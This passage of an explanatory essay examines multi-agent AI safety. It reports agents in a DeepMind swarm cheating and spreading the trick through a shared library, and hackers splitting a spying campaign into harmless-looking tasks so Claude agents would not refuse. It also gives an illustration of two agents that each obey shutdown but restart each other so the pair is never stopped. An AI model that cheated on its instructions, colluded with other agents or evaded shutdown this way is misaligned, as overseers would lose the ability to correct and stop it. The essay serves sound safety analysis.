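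But openness may not explain the difference. As Anderson points out, an agent was unlikely to find the July group's message board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat, so the more honest agents may never have seen it. By contrast, every agent in DeepMind's swarm could read the library. The two groups also used different models on different tasks, so we can't conclude from the comparison that an open channel would have led any of the July agents to object.

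### Safe agents in an unsafe group

Developers mostly test agents one at a time. Anderson argues that many safety properties do not carry over from individuals to groups. For example, in a spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, hackers divided the work into tasks that looked harmless on their own and gave them to different Claude agents. An agent that refuses harmful requests offers little protection if none of the requests it receives look harmful.

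Anderson also cites a formal result by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, who show that agents can be corrigible individually but not collectively. An agent is corrigible if it lets people correct it or shut it down. As a simple illustration, separate from their result, suppose two agents keep a website running. Each stops immediately when a person tells it to, but also restarts its partner whenever it finds the partner stopped, because the site needs both. Both agents obey every order, but a person who stops them one at a time will never shut down the pair if the running agent has time to restart its partner between orders.

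The remedy is to give both orders at once or to forbid restarts without permission. The designer can find it by looking at how the two agents interact, without knowing how either works inside. But the formal result shows only that such groups are possible, not how common they are. Testing individuals is still useful, because an agent that fails either test should not join the group.

DeepMind's swarm is a less clear example of the problem, because prover-theta broke its instructions before any other agent was involved. The group added scale. A hundred agents are more likely than one to include a cheat, and the library then made the trick available to all of them. Even the 84 honest reports from Claude Opus 5.5 are compatible with a failure rate of 3 per cent. If agents failed independently at that rate, about 95 per cent of swarms of 100 would contain at least one that broke the rule. How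 far the cheating then spread would depend on how the other agents responded.

Defenders of the field can reply that researchers had expected this kind of trouble. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), Hammond and colleagues warned that groups of agents might develop dangerous abilities or goals that no single agent has. In June 2026, a month before the attack on Hugging Face, Google DeepMind's *Scaling AI Safety Research for a Multi-Agent World* announced up to $10 million for research on interacting agents.

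These warnings correctly predicted the kind of event, which is what Fromm expects designers of complex systems to be able to foresee. They left out which agents would band together, how many would join and what would set them off. A forecast like this can still justify precautions that do not depend on those details, such as recording messages between agents and keeping a way to stop all of them at once. It helps only if someone acts on it. According to Anderson, OpenAI had deliberately switched off its monitoring for the tests in which the July attack began, and nobody at DeepMind was reading the agents' complaints as they were filed.
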